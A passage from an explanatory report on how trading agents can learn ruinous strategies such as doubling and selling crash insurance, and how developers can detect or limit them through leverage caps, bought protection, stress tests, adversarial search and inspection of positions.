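where B is the most the agent may borrow. With B at 100, a share price of 100 and a portfolio worth 3.16, the agent can hold 1.03 shares. If the portfolio then loses 20 and the price is still 100, the limit drops to 0.83. The agent has to reduce its position after a loss, when a doubler would increase it. But the cap didn't stop agents with low confidence levels from speculating within the limit.

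Suppose a gambler bets 1 on a fair coin and doubles her bet after each loss until she wins. Capping each round at five bets instead of ten reduces her largest loss from 1,023 to 31, but she loses 1 round in 32 instead of 1 in 1,024. Her average profit is zero either way. The more frequent losses are useful because a training run or a test is far more likely to include one.

Limiting leverage enough to survive a crash substantially reduces a put seller's ordinary profit. The earlier seller, whose puts started 7 per cent below the market, can survive a 30 per cent fall with leverage of at most about 4, and a 50 per cent fall with at most about 2.2, though a deeper crash could still ruin her. Compared with leverage of 7, these limits reduce her calm-market gains over the risk-free rate by roughly 40 and 70 per cent.

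The cap should limit the total strike price of the puts. Margin and recent volatility both fall in calm markets, so a cap based on either would let the agent sell more puts, as Capital Decimation Partners did. A cap that forces quick sales after a loss can make a crash worse if many traders use the same rule.

### Bought protection

An agent can also buy a put with a lower strike price for every put it sells. In the earlier example, a $70 put sold for $2.20 a share. Suppose a $60 put costs $0.60. The seller's largest gain per contract, which is also her ordinary profit, falls 27 per cent, from $220 to $160. Her largest possible loss falls from $6,780 to $840. This protection fails if the firm that sold the $60 put can't pay, or if the agent responds to the lower risk by selling eight times as many contracts.

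Requiring protection during training could do more than limit individual losses, because the premium reduces reward even in data without a crash. In the toy game, fair insurance that covers the full difference between a gain of 1 and a loss of 150 has a premium of 0.01 × 151 = 1.51 per step. An insured player loses 0.51 at every step, whether or not a crash occurs, so even an agent trained on a sample without crashes would choose the safe action. In the game with a rare loss of 50, the premium is 0.51, and the agent still earns 0.49 per step.

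This works only if the price of protection is roughly right. The agent will refuse some good trades if protection is overpriced, as index options seem to have been for many years, and will take some bad ones if calm markets make protection too cheap. None of the experiments above tested this approach directly, but it's one of the few ways to give an agent information about crashes that its price history doesn't contain.

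### Stress tests and adversarial search

A stress test estimates what would happen to the agent in a chosen scenario, such as a 30 per cent fall in the market. For a put seller, applying the fall to its current positions shows most of the effect. LJM's own tests of this kind showed the danger clearly, but the firm allegedly dismissed them. A doubler's opening position would easily pass the same test, so testers need to run the whole policy through a series of losses and see what it buys next.

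Random testing can miss the risk of ruin when a doubler has plenty of money. If she can cover 20 bets, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that she will be ruined in 1,000 random rounds. In an adversarial search, a second program chooses the market's moves to make the agent lose as much as possible. Here it would choose tails every time and ruin her in 20 tosses.

The search needs limits, because almost any policy fails if prices can do anything. One approach, used by Buehler and colleagues, is to let the tester change the probabilities of the simulated paths but limit the total change, measured by relative entropy. Their smaller limit of 0.05, applied to one step of the toy game, lets the tester raise the chance of a crash from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. In the version with a loss of 50, this turns an average gain of 0.49 into an average loss of about 1.8. Changing the probabilities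 can't reveal a crash if none of the simulated paths contains one, but a search that can create new prices could still find it.

These tests take computing time, but they reduce profit only if developers reject or restrict an agent because of them. Stricter scenarios will exclude more good strategies. Both kinds of test can also miss losses that depend on other traders. A simulator that left out the funds' own purchases would have missed much of the danger in February 2018, however thoroughly the adversary searched.

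### Inspecting positions

Developers can often spot a dangerous policy from its positions before it has lost any money. In the confidence-level experiment by François and colleagues, comparing the agents' holdings with the delta hedge clearly separated those that were hedging from those that weren't. This test needs a lot of ordinary market data, but the data don't have to include a crash. It works less well for an agent that trades for profit, because there is no standard position to compare the agent's holdings with.

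A tester can check for doubling by giving the agent the same market conditions several times and changing only its past profit or loss. If the agent buys more as the reported loss grows, it has probably learned some form of doubling. For a network with memory, the tester must also supply a consistent history of trades, since the network may have inferred its losses from earlier prices.

Chen made inspection easier by giving the agent only two inputs, the index level and the client portfolio's exposure to it. The agent couldn't see its own profits, and the researchers could chart its average behaviour across both inputs. However, an agent with so little information may miss good trades. To check for insurance selling, testers should list every option the agent has sold, with its strike price and expiry date, and add up what it would owe in a severe fall. They need the complete trade log because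 end-of-day positions would miss options sold and closed within the day.
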